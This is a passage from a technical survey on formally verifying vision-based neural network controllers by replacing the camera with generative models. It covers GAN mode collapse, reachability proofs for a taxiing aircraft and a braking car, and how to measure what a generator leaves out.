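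An ideal discriminator would indirectly penalise a generator for omitting some kinds of real image. It would give each image a score of $p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}} + p_g)$, where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_g$ are how often such an image occurs among real and generated images. Suppose half the real images show sun and half show rain, but the generator draws only perfect sunny scenes. Sunny images are twice as common among the generated images as among the real ones, so they score $0.5/(0.5 + 1)$, or one third. The generator could score higher by drawing some rain. With an ideal discriminator and unlimited data, this pressure would continue until the generated images matched the real ones in every respect.

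Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot distinguish the full variety of real images from a fixed collection of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ of them, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in average score that still counts as a pass. The result holds because there are a limited number of substantially different discriminators of a given size, and a large enough random collection gives nearly the right average score for all of them at once. A generator could therefore pass its training test by producing only that collection. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

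Researchers call this failure "mode collapse" or "mode dropping", where a mode is a cluster of similar images, such as rainy roads. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) points to a further cause. One explanation of GAN training is that it minimises reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for producing unlikely images but only mildly for neglecting likely ones. A model can then do well by drawing perfect images of only a few kinds of scene.

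### Counting faces with the birthday paradox

The theorem shows that a generator with little variety can pass, not that real ones have little variety. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested this with the birthday paradox. In a group of just 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. In general, if a generator produces $N$ images with equal probability, the chance of at least one duplicate among $m$ samples is about

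$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2N}\right)$$

Duplicates in a small sample therefore suggest a small $N$. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, used software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for near-duplicates. They repeated this with batches of different sizes.

For a standard GAN trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. At 50%, the formula gives an $N$ of about 115,000. At 640 images the chance rose to 90%, which gives about 89,000. Arora and Zhang use the rougher rule $m^2$ and conclude that the GAN produces fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, after training on more than 200,000 photographs. The duplicated faces were not copies of training images, so a check for memorised photographs would not have revealed the limited variety. Another type of GAN needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about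 a million distinct faces. A third, trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, produced a duplicate after only 50 cars, which suggests about 2,500 distinct cars by the same rule.

These GANs are old, and Arora and Zhang found that variety grew with the size of the discriminator before levelling off. The test can also understate variety, because if one image made up 10% of the output, duplicates would soon appear even if the rest were endlessly varied. This matters for a proof, which covers every image that some permitted latent value produces, however rare. Duplicates show that a generator concentrates on a few images, but not which images it can never produce.

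### Missing objects and images at the edge

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined which objects GANs leave out of their images. The researchers used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, and compared the area of each class in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. A GAN trained on pictures of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. The researchers then took real photographs containing these objects and searched for the closest image that the generator's later layers could produce. Those layers can produce everything the whole generator can and more, so if they cannot produce an image, neither can the generator. In the closest matches, large human figures were missing rather than badly drawn, and the scene looked fine without them.

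An omission like this would be serious in a street simulator that relied on its latent variables to produce pedestrians. The streets would look realistic, but it would be easy to prove that the car brakes for every pedestrian because there would be hardly any. Better GANs omit less. Bau and colleagues scored three bedroom generators at 428, 85 and 23 on a measure of the difference in object areas between generated and real images, where lower is better, though even the best generated too few people.

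A generator can also produce faulty images. Katz and colleagues drew their two latent variables from the range −1 to 1. When they examined their first verification results, they found that values near the edges often gave images with visible artefacts. They narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which did not significantly reduce how closely the generator could match the training images but removed 36% of the latent space from the claim. A verifier has to cover the whole range, including faulty regions that random tests might seldom reach.

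### Images that no longer match their labels

Some generated images are realistic but show the wrong thing. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people judge the output of five test generators. Each tool began with images of a known class, such as the digit 5, and altered them until a classifier gave a different answer. That answer is an error only if people still see a 5. Riccio and Tonella called an image valid if people could assign it to any class in the task, then checked whether it had kept its original class. Two people judged each image, and it was discarded if they disagreed.

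People recognised a digit in 90% of the house-number images from Sinvad, a tool that searches the latent space of a generative model, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. Feature Perturbations, which alters the inner layers of a GAN, produced fewer valid images (81%), but 46% of those kept their label. On handwritten digits, nearly all the images from both tools were valid, but little more than half kept their label. DLFuzz, which only adds faint noise to real images, kept the label in 99% of its handwritten digits, though its images stay very close to the originals. On photographs of pizza, Feature Perturbations made only 20 images, but all those on which the judges agreed were valid and still showed a pizza.

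These rates are probably worse than random samples from the same generators would give, because the tools searched for images where the label and the classifier disagree. A tool can produce such an image by turning a 5 into a 6 while the label stays 5, even if the classifier has made no mistake. A verifier's counterexamples can mislead in the same way, so they need checking too.

Software can do only part of this checking. Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators, which flag images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. The validators agreed with people on validity 78% of the time. Both accepted all of Sinvad's pizza images, including 4 of the 10 agreed cases in which people saw no real object. Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label.

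### Filling gaps in a railway's operating domain

Siemens tried using a GAN to cover parts of an ODD for which it had few test images. Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023), in *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, started from 8,500 labelled photographs taken from the front of trains and trams. Their GAN takes a label map, which fixes where the rails, people and vehicles are, and a style for each kind of object. The researchers sorted the styles into clusters and found clusters for cloudy, sunny and night skies. They could then redraw a daytime scene at night by replacing the style of the sky, but adding snow required changing the style of everything in the picture.

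They made four new versions of their 1,360 test images and ran a network that labels each pixel. Its scores, again measured by overlap, include these:

| Class | Original | Cloudy | Sunny | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail track | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| People | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Cars | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Vehicles on the rails | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

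In the redrawn night images, the network finds the track but misses most of what might be standing on it. Much of this loss probably comes from redrawing the image at all, rather than from darkness. Sunshine should not make people much harder to see, yet their score falls from 0.62 to 0.48 in the sunny images, almost half of the total drop at night. Decker and colleagues saw significant artefacts in scenes with buildings, people and cars, while sky, vegetation and rails came out well. In one sequence, they gradually darkened a scene with a vehicle on the track ahead. The network stopped detecting the vehicle, but by then the vehicle looked unnatural. They advise having a person inspect such cases one by one.

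The GAN filled the gaps in that every test scene now had a night version. For people and vehicles, where a missed detection could be fatal, the results suggest which real night-time images Siemens should collect, but they are weak evidence of how the network performs at night.

### What diffusion models have taken over

Diffusion models now do much of this image editing. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *ContRail* (2024) uses Stable Diffusion, a large public diffusion model, to make railway images that follow a given layout. It argues that a generator trained from scratch on railway data mostly reproduces the conditions in that data, while Stable Diffusion can add settings it learned from other images. *RailSyn* (2026) addresses obstacles, which Decker and colleagues had left for future work.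 It adds foreign objects to railway scenes and plans a plausible position for each, given the track and surroundings. A safety case needs separate evidence for what a model learned outside railway data, because snow learned from other pictures may not look like snow through a train's camera.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders as sources of test images. The same search program altered the latent variables of each until a classifier failed, and 364 people judged the results. These are some of the figures for GANs and diffusion models, using the larger of two search steps:

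| Task | Model | Valid images | Valid images that kept their label | Time to generate an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 70% | 63% | 0.7 ms |
| | Diffusion | 40% | 34% | 961 ms |
| Small photographs of ten classes | GAN | 32% | 23% | 1.7 ms |
| | Diffusion | 62% | 69% | 1,903 ms |
| Pizza | GAN | 87% | 51% | 21 ms |
| | Diffusion | 100% | 86% | 1,946 ms |

The GAN was better on simple grey digits, and the diffusion model was better on photographs. The comparison reflects training as well as design, because the diffusion model had already learned from a huge collection of images before the researchers adapted it to each task, and for pizza they adapted it to pizza images alone. The diffusion model was also about 90 to 1,400 times slower, which matters when a search needs thousands of images.

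A simulator's size matters more than its speed when the goal is a mathematical proof. Stable Diffusion passes its latent image through a large network many times, and a verifier would have to track every possible value through every pass. The version that Maryam and colleagues used also has 16,384 latent variables, compared with 100 or 128 for their GANs. A GAN's generator needs only one pass, but ordinary GANs are still unsuitable because most verifiers require plain layered networks built from simple units such as ReLUs.

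Katz and colleagues dealt with this by training a full GAN first and then a small network to copy it. The copy has four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They trained it mainly to match the GAN's images pixel by pixel, with a small reward for a high discriminator score. When they instead trained the small network directly against the discriminator, it suffered mode collapse and seemed to draw only the runway between the dashes of the centre line. The copy reproduced the dashes, and its images looked very similar to the real views, although each view had only 128 pixels.

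## Proving a controller safe on every image a generator can produce

A network that reads single images almost correctly can still steer a vehicle off the road, because each steering decision changes what the camera sees next and small errors can add up. Katz and colleagues showed in 2021 how to prove a property of this whole loop. They replaced the camera with a GAN's generator and calculated every position a taxiing aircraft could reach if, at each decision, it received any image the generator can make. Later researchers, who call this surrogate verification, have made the calculation more precise but disagree about how much variation the generator should contain.

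### The aircraft and its substitute camera

The aircraft taxis down a runway at a constant 5 metres per second. Two numbers describe its state: its distance $p$ from the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other, and the angle $\theta$ between its heading and the line. With a steering angle $\phi$, the state changes from one time step to the next as follows:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

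Here $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $L$ is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. The equations are a second simulator. They leave out wind, tyre slip and changes in speed, so a safety case would have to justify using them.

The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with the camera on the aircraft's right wing. Software reduces each image from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones. A neural network estimates the position and heading from these 128 pixels, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

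$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

The estimate $\hat p$ is in metres, and both angles are in degrees. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and parallel to it, the rule sets the steering angle to 3.7 degrees back towards the line.

To replace the camera, Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 of the small images, labelled with $p$ and $\theta$, and then trained a simpler network to imitate it. Katz, Corso and Strong add in their code documentation, *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, that these images all show a clean 200-metre stretch of one runway. Two latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, represent whatever differs between images taken at the same $p$ and $\theta$, such as the aircraft's distance along the runway.

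As in *Generate and Verify*, the generator and the perception network then form a single network with only a few inputs, here $p$, $\theta$, $z_1$ and $z_2$.

### From steering angles to reachable cells

Katz and colleagues laid a grid over the possible states, with positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees. They cut each range into 128 equal parts, which gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees. For every cell $c$, a verifier bounds the lowest and highest steering angles the controller could choose:

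$$\phi_{\min}(c) \;\le\; \phi(p,\theta,z) \;\le\; \phi_{\max}(c) \qquad \text{for all } (p,\theta)\in c,\ z\in Z$$

$Z$ is the permitted range of the two latent variables. The bounds therefore hold for every state in the cell and every image the generator can produce for those states.

The equations of motion then give a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in when it next chooses a steering angle. The box is easy to calculate because, within the grid, a larger heading or steering angle never leads to a smaller position or heading later. Putting the lowest values into the equations gives one corner of the box, and putting in the highest gives the opposite corner. Every cell that overlaps the box is a possible next cell. If $N(c)$ is the set of possible next cells from $c$, and $C_k$ contains the cells the aircraft may occupy after $k$ decisions, then

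$$C_{k+1} = \bigcup_{c\in C_k} N(c)$$

These cells are certain to contain the true reachable set, though they usually contain other states too. If $C_{k+1}$ equals $C_k$, every later round gives the same cells, so the proof covers all future time, which no finite number of simulated runs can do.

To find the safe starting states, the program works backwards. It marks every cell beyond the edges of the runway, which are 10 metres from the centre line. It then marks every cell whose possible next cells include a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The aircraft cannot leave the runway if it starts in an unmarked cell. A marked cell may also be safe, because the boxes include states the aircraft would never reach.

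### One cell through one second

The controller chooses a steering angle once a second and holds it until the next choice. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) rebuilt the system in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling* and give its time step as 0.05 seconds, so each choice lasts for 20 steps.

In the cell with positions from 5.156 to 5.328 metres and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, a perfect perception network would make the rule steer between −4.1 and −3.8 degrees. If the verifier finds that the steering angle can be anywhere between −5 and −3 degrees across all the generator's images, the network could misjudge the aircraft's position by a little over a metre and still stay within that range.

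At a steering angle of −5 degrees, the heading changes by $0.05\tan(-5°)$ radians per step, or about −0.25 degrees, for a total of −5.01 degrees over the 20 steps in the second. At −3 degrees, the total change is −3.00 degrees. The position changes by $0.25\sin\theta$ metres per step. Over the 20 steps, the aircraft moves 20.8 centimetres closer to the line with the lowest heading and the hardest turn, and 8.4 centimetres closer with the highest heading and the gentlest turn.

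| | Position | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cell | 5.156 to 5.328 m | 0° to 0.47° |
| Box after one second | 4.95 to 5.24 m | −5.01° to −2.53° |
| All cells that overlap the box | 4.81 to 5.33 m | −5.16° to −2.34° |

The box overlaps three columns and six rows of the grid, so this cell has 18 possible next cells. Together they cover almost twice the area of the box. The aircraft has moved towards the line in every case, yet the outermost cells extend as far from the line as the starting cell did. The next round of the calculation has to start from all 18 cells.

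### What the taxiing proof covers

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere across the runway's width with a small enough heading error. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeated the analysis with their own tools and were able to show that 90% of the state space was safe.

Katz and colleagues also calculated which cells could be reached from all positions within 10 metres of the line and all headings within 10 degrees of it. These cells converged on the centre of the runway and stopped changing after 20 seconds, according to the chart that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reproduce. When Cai and colleagues reran the same method, this took 22 seconds.

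The proof lets the latent variables take new values at every decision, so it covers an aircraft whose view changes arbitrarily from one second to the next, as if it had jumped to another point along the runway. Real views change more smoothly, which means the proof covers many image sequences that no flight would produce. Including these sequences makes the claim stronger but harder to prove.

Katz and colleagues weakened the claim in another respect when they cut the latent range to ±0.8 to avoid artefacts. This was reasonable because an aircraft's failure on an image no camera would produce is not worth preventing.

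However, the cut also removes any realistic images near the edges of the range. It came after a first round of verification, when a narrower range could only make the proof easier. A safety case would have to state the exclusion, but a pilot could not tell by looking at the runway whether the latent variables were between −0.8 and 0.8.

### Fewer states that the aircraft cannot reach

In the worked example, the upper corner of the box combines the position furthest from the line with the gentlest turn, but the steering rule tends to turn harder when the aircraft is further out. The original method misses this connection because it bounds the steering angle for the whole cell and does not record which state led to which angle. Cai and colleagues call the resulting excess one-step error. Rounding up to whole cells adds what they call multi-step error, which grows with each round.

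They reduce one-step error by composition, analysing the generator, the controller and the motion as one calculation. They first added the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, but this failed because the verifier's initial rough bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite. They then used a verifier that divides the network's behaviour into linear pieces and records how the steering angle depends on the state in each piece. They approximated the equations of motion by straight lines, with a margin for the error. The resulting shapes fit the reachable states much more closely than a box does.

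To reduce multi-step error, the method unrolls the loop. It connects two copies of the whole loop, so that the state leaving one enters the other, and rounds to whole cells less often. Each copy has its own two latent variables, so the view can still change between decisions.

| Taxiing aircraft | Original method | Composition | Composition with two steps unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after one decision | 18 | 13 | – |
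| Cells reachable after two decisions | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final set near the centre line | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Computing time for the whole grid | – | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

Unrolling one extra step took 77 times as much computing. The added precision matters most when the safety margin is thin. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method also failed, but composition without the extra step was enough to prove it.

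### The car that could not be proved to stop

Cai and colleagues then studied a car that must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. The car's state is its distance from that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divided the possible states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The generator produces a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image from the distance and four latent variables, and the controller sets the brakes 20 times a second.

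Analysing only one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres away and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Such a car travels at most 1.5 centimetres between decisions. If it starts near the edge of its cell, though, it may cross into the next one, and the calculation must then allow for it being anywhere in that cell, including 60 centimetres further on. Rounding can also hide the effect of braking, because a car that has slowed slightly is still in the same speed cell. After about a hundred decisions, or five seconds, the calculation has moved an almost stationary car the 60 metres to the obstacle.

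Unrolling more steps helped, and so did making the controller slower:

| Braking decisions per second | Cells with a crash in simulation | Proved safe, one step | Proved safe, two steps | Proved safe, three steps | Undecided after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

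The slower controllers crash from slightly more cells, but they are much easier to prove safe. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same with the aircraft, where the share of states they could prove safe fell from 90% at one decision per second to 76% at ten and zero at a hundred. So a developer who needs a certificate has a reason to choose a controller that reacts more slowly.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to avoid this by analysing a controller that steers continuously. In each cell, they approximated the controller with a linear rule and an error margin, and they reported 84% of the states as safe. This figure is not yet proven, because in about 80% of the cells existing verifiers could neither confirm nor refute that the margin was wide enough.

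The braking proofs also cover very little visual variation. In training, each of the four latent variables follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but Cai and colleagues limited each one to ±0.01 for verification. About four in a billion random draws have all four values in that range, so at any given distance the verifier considers practically one image. They acknowledge that wider ranges and more latent variables would require faster methods.

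### Removing the latent variables

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping latent variables. They say that because an unlabelled latent variable has no physical meaning, developers have to set wide bounds on it, so the verifier must consider many images that the real camera would never produce. Their deterministic world model takes only the state as input and always draws the same image for a given state. Despite its name, the model only generates images, and ordinary equations of motion predict how the scene evolves.

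They train it to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\lVert C(\hat I) - C(I)\rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the real image, $\hat I$ is the generated one and $C$ is the controller. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures the difference between the images pixel by pixel, with more weight on the pixels that affect the controller. To find those pixels, the software blanks out one small patch at a time and measures how much the controller's action changes. The other term penalises the generator when the controller reacts differently to the generated image than to the real one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty.

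Geng and colleagues tested the model on three standard control exercises and a braking car in the driving simulator CARLA. For comparison, they trained a conditional GAN with two latent variables for each task. They calculated the reachable states over 20 time steps from the same ten sets of starting states for both generators. The proof range in this table is the width of the calculated range of the safety or success margin. A narrower range makes it easier to decide whether the system meets its requirement.

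| Task | Error in the controller's action, GAN | Error in the controller's action, deterministic model | Proof range, GAN | Proof range, deterministic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Brake for a stopped car | 0.123 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

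The deterministic model was better on every task, by a factor of 69 for the proof range of the balancing pole. But in the first three tasks, a simple program draws the scene, and the same state always gives the same picture. The GAN's latent variables therefore have nothing real to represent in these tasks, and any variation they add is an error.

On a road, the same distance can produce many different images. If a pixel's brightness is 0.8 in half the training images at one distance, because of sunshine, and 0.4 in the other half, because of shade, a model trained to minimize squared error would learn 0.6, which neither condition produces. Geng and colleagues concede that the model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

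Training the generator against the controller can also make its images less accurate. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 100, the image error grew by a factor of 2.8 to 10.8, though the simulated systems still followed almost the right paths. They say the model then fits the controller rather than the camera. They chose a $\lambda$ of 0.1, which keeps the images accurate. Still, a generator trained this way provides less independent evidence about the controller, and a developer who retrains the controller may have to retrain the generator too.

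Geng and colleagues found that, even without latent variables, the generator and controller caused 67% to 78% of the excess width of the computed reachable sets, and the equations of motion caused the rest. They therefore split an undecided cell along the variable that most changes the controller's actions in a simulated run. For the pole on a cart, which has four state variables, this left 8% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when they split all four variables at once. For a braking car with four variables, 56% remained undecided.

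### Using the sun as a latent variable

Akinwande and colleagues keep latent variables but tie them to physical quantities. Their colour model of the braking scene, published in September 2026, has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 240 simulated drives, each with a different sun altitude, and trained a generator with fewer than 29,000 parameters on 150 of them. They never adjusted the generator to suit the controller.

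On colour frames from the held-out drives, this generator scored 0.823 for structural similarity, and Cai and colleagues' colour GAN scored 0.489. The test gave this generator an advantage because it received the correct sun altitude for each frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at their middle values. The GAN may also have been trained on different scenes, since Cai and colleagues did not publish its training data. The gap was smaller on the runway images, where both generators were trained on the same set, with scores of 0.904 and 0.849.

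Akinwande and colleagues also improved the proof procedure. Their program first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it calculates the reachable states forwards in time and divides the cell into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. It then tries unrolling on any cells that remain undecided. Finally, it works backwards from a collision to show that the states it has calculated cannot lead to one.

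| Generator and procedure | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model with sun altitude, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

With the greyscale GAN, the researchers proved 3,774 cells safe by working backwards and three by unrolling. The greyscale result is the only one of the three that decides every cell, but it still limits the latent variables to ±0.01. The colour model's result covers any height of the sun but is incomplete, mostly because the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the cells.

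For the colour model, they also had to replace the benchmark's perception network because it uses attention, which verifiers handle badly. In about 10 GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with a simpler network, but only 10 with one of the original size. The simpler network misjudged distances by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for the larger one, so, as with the slower controllers, the system that is easier to verify is worse at driving.

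### How much variation to claim

Proofs with and without latent variables establish different claims:

$$\forall s\in S,\ \Phi(s, f(g(s))) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall s\in S,\ \forall z\in Z,\ \Phi(s, f(g(s,z)))$$

A developer can make any generator with latent variables deterministic by fixing $z$ at a single value, which makes the proof easier because it covers fewer images. Geng and colleagues are right that this loses nothing if the extra images were unrealistic, and their measurements show that the GANs they trained were less accurate and harder to verify. A deterministic model could suit a fixed camera in a factory where the lighting never changes. For an outdoor camera, it would exclude most of what makes the images hard to read, and a reader could not tell this from the safety claim.

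Akinwande and colleagues offer a better basis for a safety case, because people can state and check a range of sun altitudes. But physical latent variables cover only what somebody thought to record. Sun altitude does not represent rain, dirt on the lens or the colour of the car ahead. Adding a variable for each brings back the list of conditions that a simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. Unlabelled latent variables can capture variation that nobody has named, but nobody can say how much of it they capture.

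Some of the imprecision comes from letting the latent variables change at every decision. In Akinwande and colleagues' proof, the sun can jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second. Fixing its altitude for each run would be more realistic and could make the proof tighter. Geng and colleagues already hold two properties of the braking car constant during each run, to represent road friction and brake wear. Their verifier divides the range of each property into cells, along with distance and speed. The sun's altitude could be handled the same way, though every extra variable multiplies the number of cells.

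Another option is to combine reachability analysis with statistical bounds, as *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2026) does, which makes part of the safety claim probabilistic rather than certain.

### Images calculated from exact geometry

For some objects, developers can avoid training a generator. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, calculate how a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking, appears to a camera. They describe the object as a set of polygons, using eight for a stop sign. Their model projects the corners of each polygon onto the camera's sensor, finds which pixels lie inside, and combines the polygons into a black-and-white image. All its parameters come from the camera and the object's dimensions.

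Santa Cruz and colleagues use this model to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation, with a guaranteed limit on its error. The guarantee holds only if the whole object is in view, the real image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set amount, and camera positions that give the same image are close together. Girard-Satabin and colleagues' bound on perception also needs the last condition, which fails when a van hides a pedestrian. Santa Cruz and colleagues state this condition explicitly and exclude the views that violate it.

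In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) handle scenes with several moving parts. For a robot arm with two links, they split the image into a background layer and one layer for each link. One link rotates around a fixed point, while the other also moves with the end of the link it is attached to. Their program bounds every pixel in each layer over a range of joint angles, then combines the layers and passes the bounds to the controller. They point out that a learned generator may miss some real images, so the calculated states may not include every state the real system can reach. Their own bounds include all of those states, provided that the scene really consists of those layers moving in those ways.

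For a narrow class of scenes, exact geometry removes the errors that come from training a generator. It can establish where the edges of a stop sign should fall in the image, but it does not model faded paint or a shadow across the sign. Santa Cruz and colleagues' guarantee also starts from a black-and-white image, so a developer would need separate evidence that the software that converts the camera's picture to black and white keeps the differences within the amount the guarantee permits.

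## Measuring what the generator leaves out

The taxiing proof does not cover images that the generator cannot make. Researchers have tried to measure how much a generator leaves out and to build a margin into the proof for small differences between generated and real images. More recently, some have stopped generating images and instead calculate bounds on the perception network's errors directly from data.

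### Precision and recall

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi et al., 2018) proposed scoring a generator's unrealistic images and its omissions separately, because a single score cannot distinguish the two faults. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) defines precision as the probability that a random generated image falls within the range of real images, and recall as the probability that a random real image falls within the range of images the generator can produce.

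Suppose half of all real images show dry roads and half show wet ones. A generator that draws only flawless dry roads has 100% precision and 50% recall. A safety proof that relies on it is easier but leaves out half of the driving, so low recall can let a false safety claim through if the controller is unsafe on wet roads. Another generator draws every real kind of road, but half of its output is nonsense, such as roads floating in the air, so it has 100% recall and 50% precision. A successful proof with this generator covers every real image, but the proof is harder than it needs to be because the controller must also cope with floating roads. Low precision can therefore block a true safety claim when the controller fails only on the nonsense images.

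Developers often give up recall to gain precision by drawing the latent variables from a narrower range, which makes the images cleaner and more alike. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues narrowed the range as far as possible in a face generator, precision was high and recall was zero. Katz and colleagues made a milder version of the same trade when they cut the range to ±0.8. The most widely used single score, the Fréchet inception distance, can hide the loss of recall. One large generator scored well on it for lemons and broccoli despite very low recall for both. Real pictures of broccoli differ so little from one another that missing most of the variety barely changes the score.

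Nobody can list all the images a large generator can produce, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate recall from samples, normally 50,000 real images and 50,000 generated ones. An image classifier converts each image into a list of features, which places it in a space where similar images lie close together. The program then draws a sphere around each generated image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as covered if it lies inside any sphere.

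This can greatly overestimate coverage. If four generated images lie on a line at 0, 10, 20 and 30, the sphere around the image at 30 reaches back to 0, so it also extends forward to 60. A real image at 55 then counts as covered, although the nearest generated image is 25 units away. The sparser the generator's output, the larger the spheres become. *CADMA* (2026) argues that geometric scores of this kind can systematically overestimate recall and rate generators with poor coverage highly.

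Räisä and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran the current measures of quality and variety through simple sanity checks, and every measure failed many of them. They conclude that "no metric is suitable for absolute evaluations". That is acceptable for a researcher who only wants to know which of two generators is better, but a safety case needs an absolute number. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) offers two replacements meant to fix these flaws, but its coverage score also depends on how often the generator produces each kind of image, which is irrelevant to a proof.

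### The distance to the nearest image the generator can make

Katz and colleagues avoid the spheres because their generator is small enough to analyse exactly. They take a training image $x_i$, recorded in state $s_i$, and look for the latent values that bring the generator closest to it:

$$d_i = \min_{z\in Z}\ \lVert x_i - g(s_i, z)\rVert_2$$

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel brightness. A neural network verifier finds the closest image in the whole latent range, not just the closest of a random sample. Recall at a distance $r$ is the share of training images with $d_i \le r$. Because the state stays fixed, a realistic picture of the runway from the wrong position does not count as a match, though it would under the general definition of recall.

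Katz and colleagues used this metric to compare the small network that copied their full GAN with the one that suffered mode collapse. The copying network's distances were smaller and varied less. In its worst match, which showed a view from near the limit of the permitted states, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The other network's worst match lacked large parts of a centre-line dash. The metric therefore detected a failure that the researchers could also see by eye, which is some evidence that it works.

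A distance of 1 could mean that a single pixel has changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels have changed by about 9% of the brightness range, since $\sqrt{128 \times 0.088^2} \approx 1$. A uniform change in brightness may not affect the steering, while one white pixel in the wrong place could look like part of the centre line. For a safety claim, the useful measure would be how much the steering angle changes. Katz and colleagues compared the network's estimates on samples of true and generated images and found similar errors. They also simulated nine taxi runs with each kind of image, and the paths were similar. Both comparisons check typical behaviour, but the proof is about the worst case.

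The metric also uses the generator's training images, so a generator that had memorised all 10,000 would score perfectly, however badly it handled new ones. Katz and colleagues state the necessary assumption that the training data represent everything the controller is expected to see. A fresh set of images would test the generator more fairly, but if they came from the same clean 200 metres of runway, they still could not reveal that the generator leaves out skid marks.

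All of these images came from the flight simulator X-Plane. The proof is therefore two steps removed from a real runway, because the generator only approximates X-Plane and X-Plane only approximates the world. The recall metric measures part of the error in the first step and none of the error in the second.

A generator will almost never reproduce a camera image exactly, so nearly every $d_i$ is greater than zero, even for images that score well. The taxiing proof has no margin for this difference, so strictly it does not cover an image that differs from a generated one by a barely visible amount. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated variation with added noise to future work.

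### A condition that carries a proof to the world

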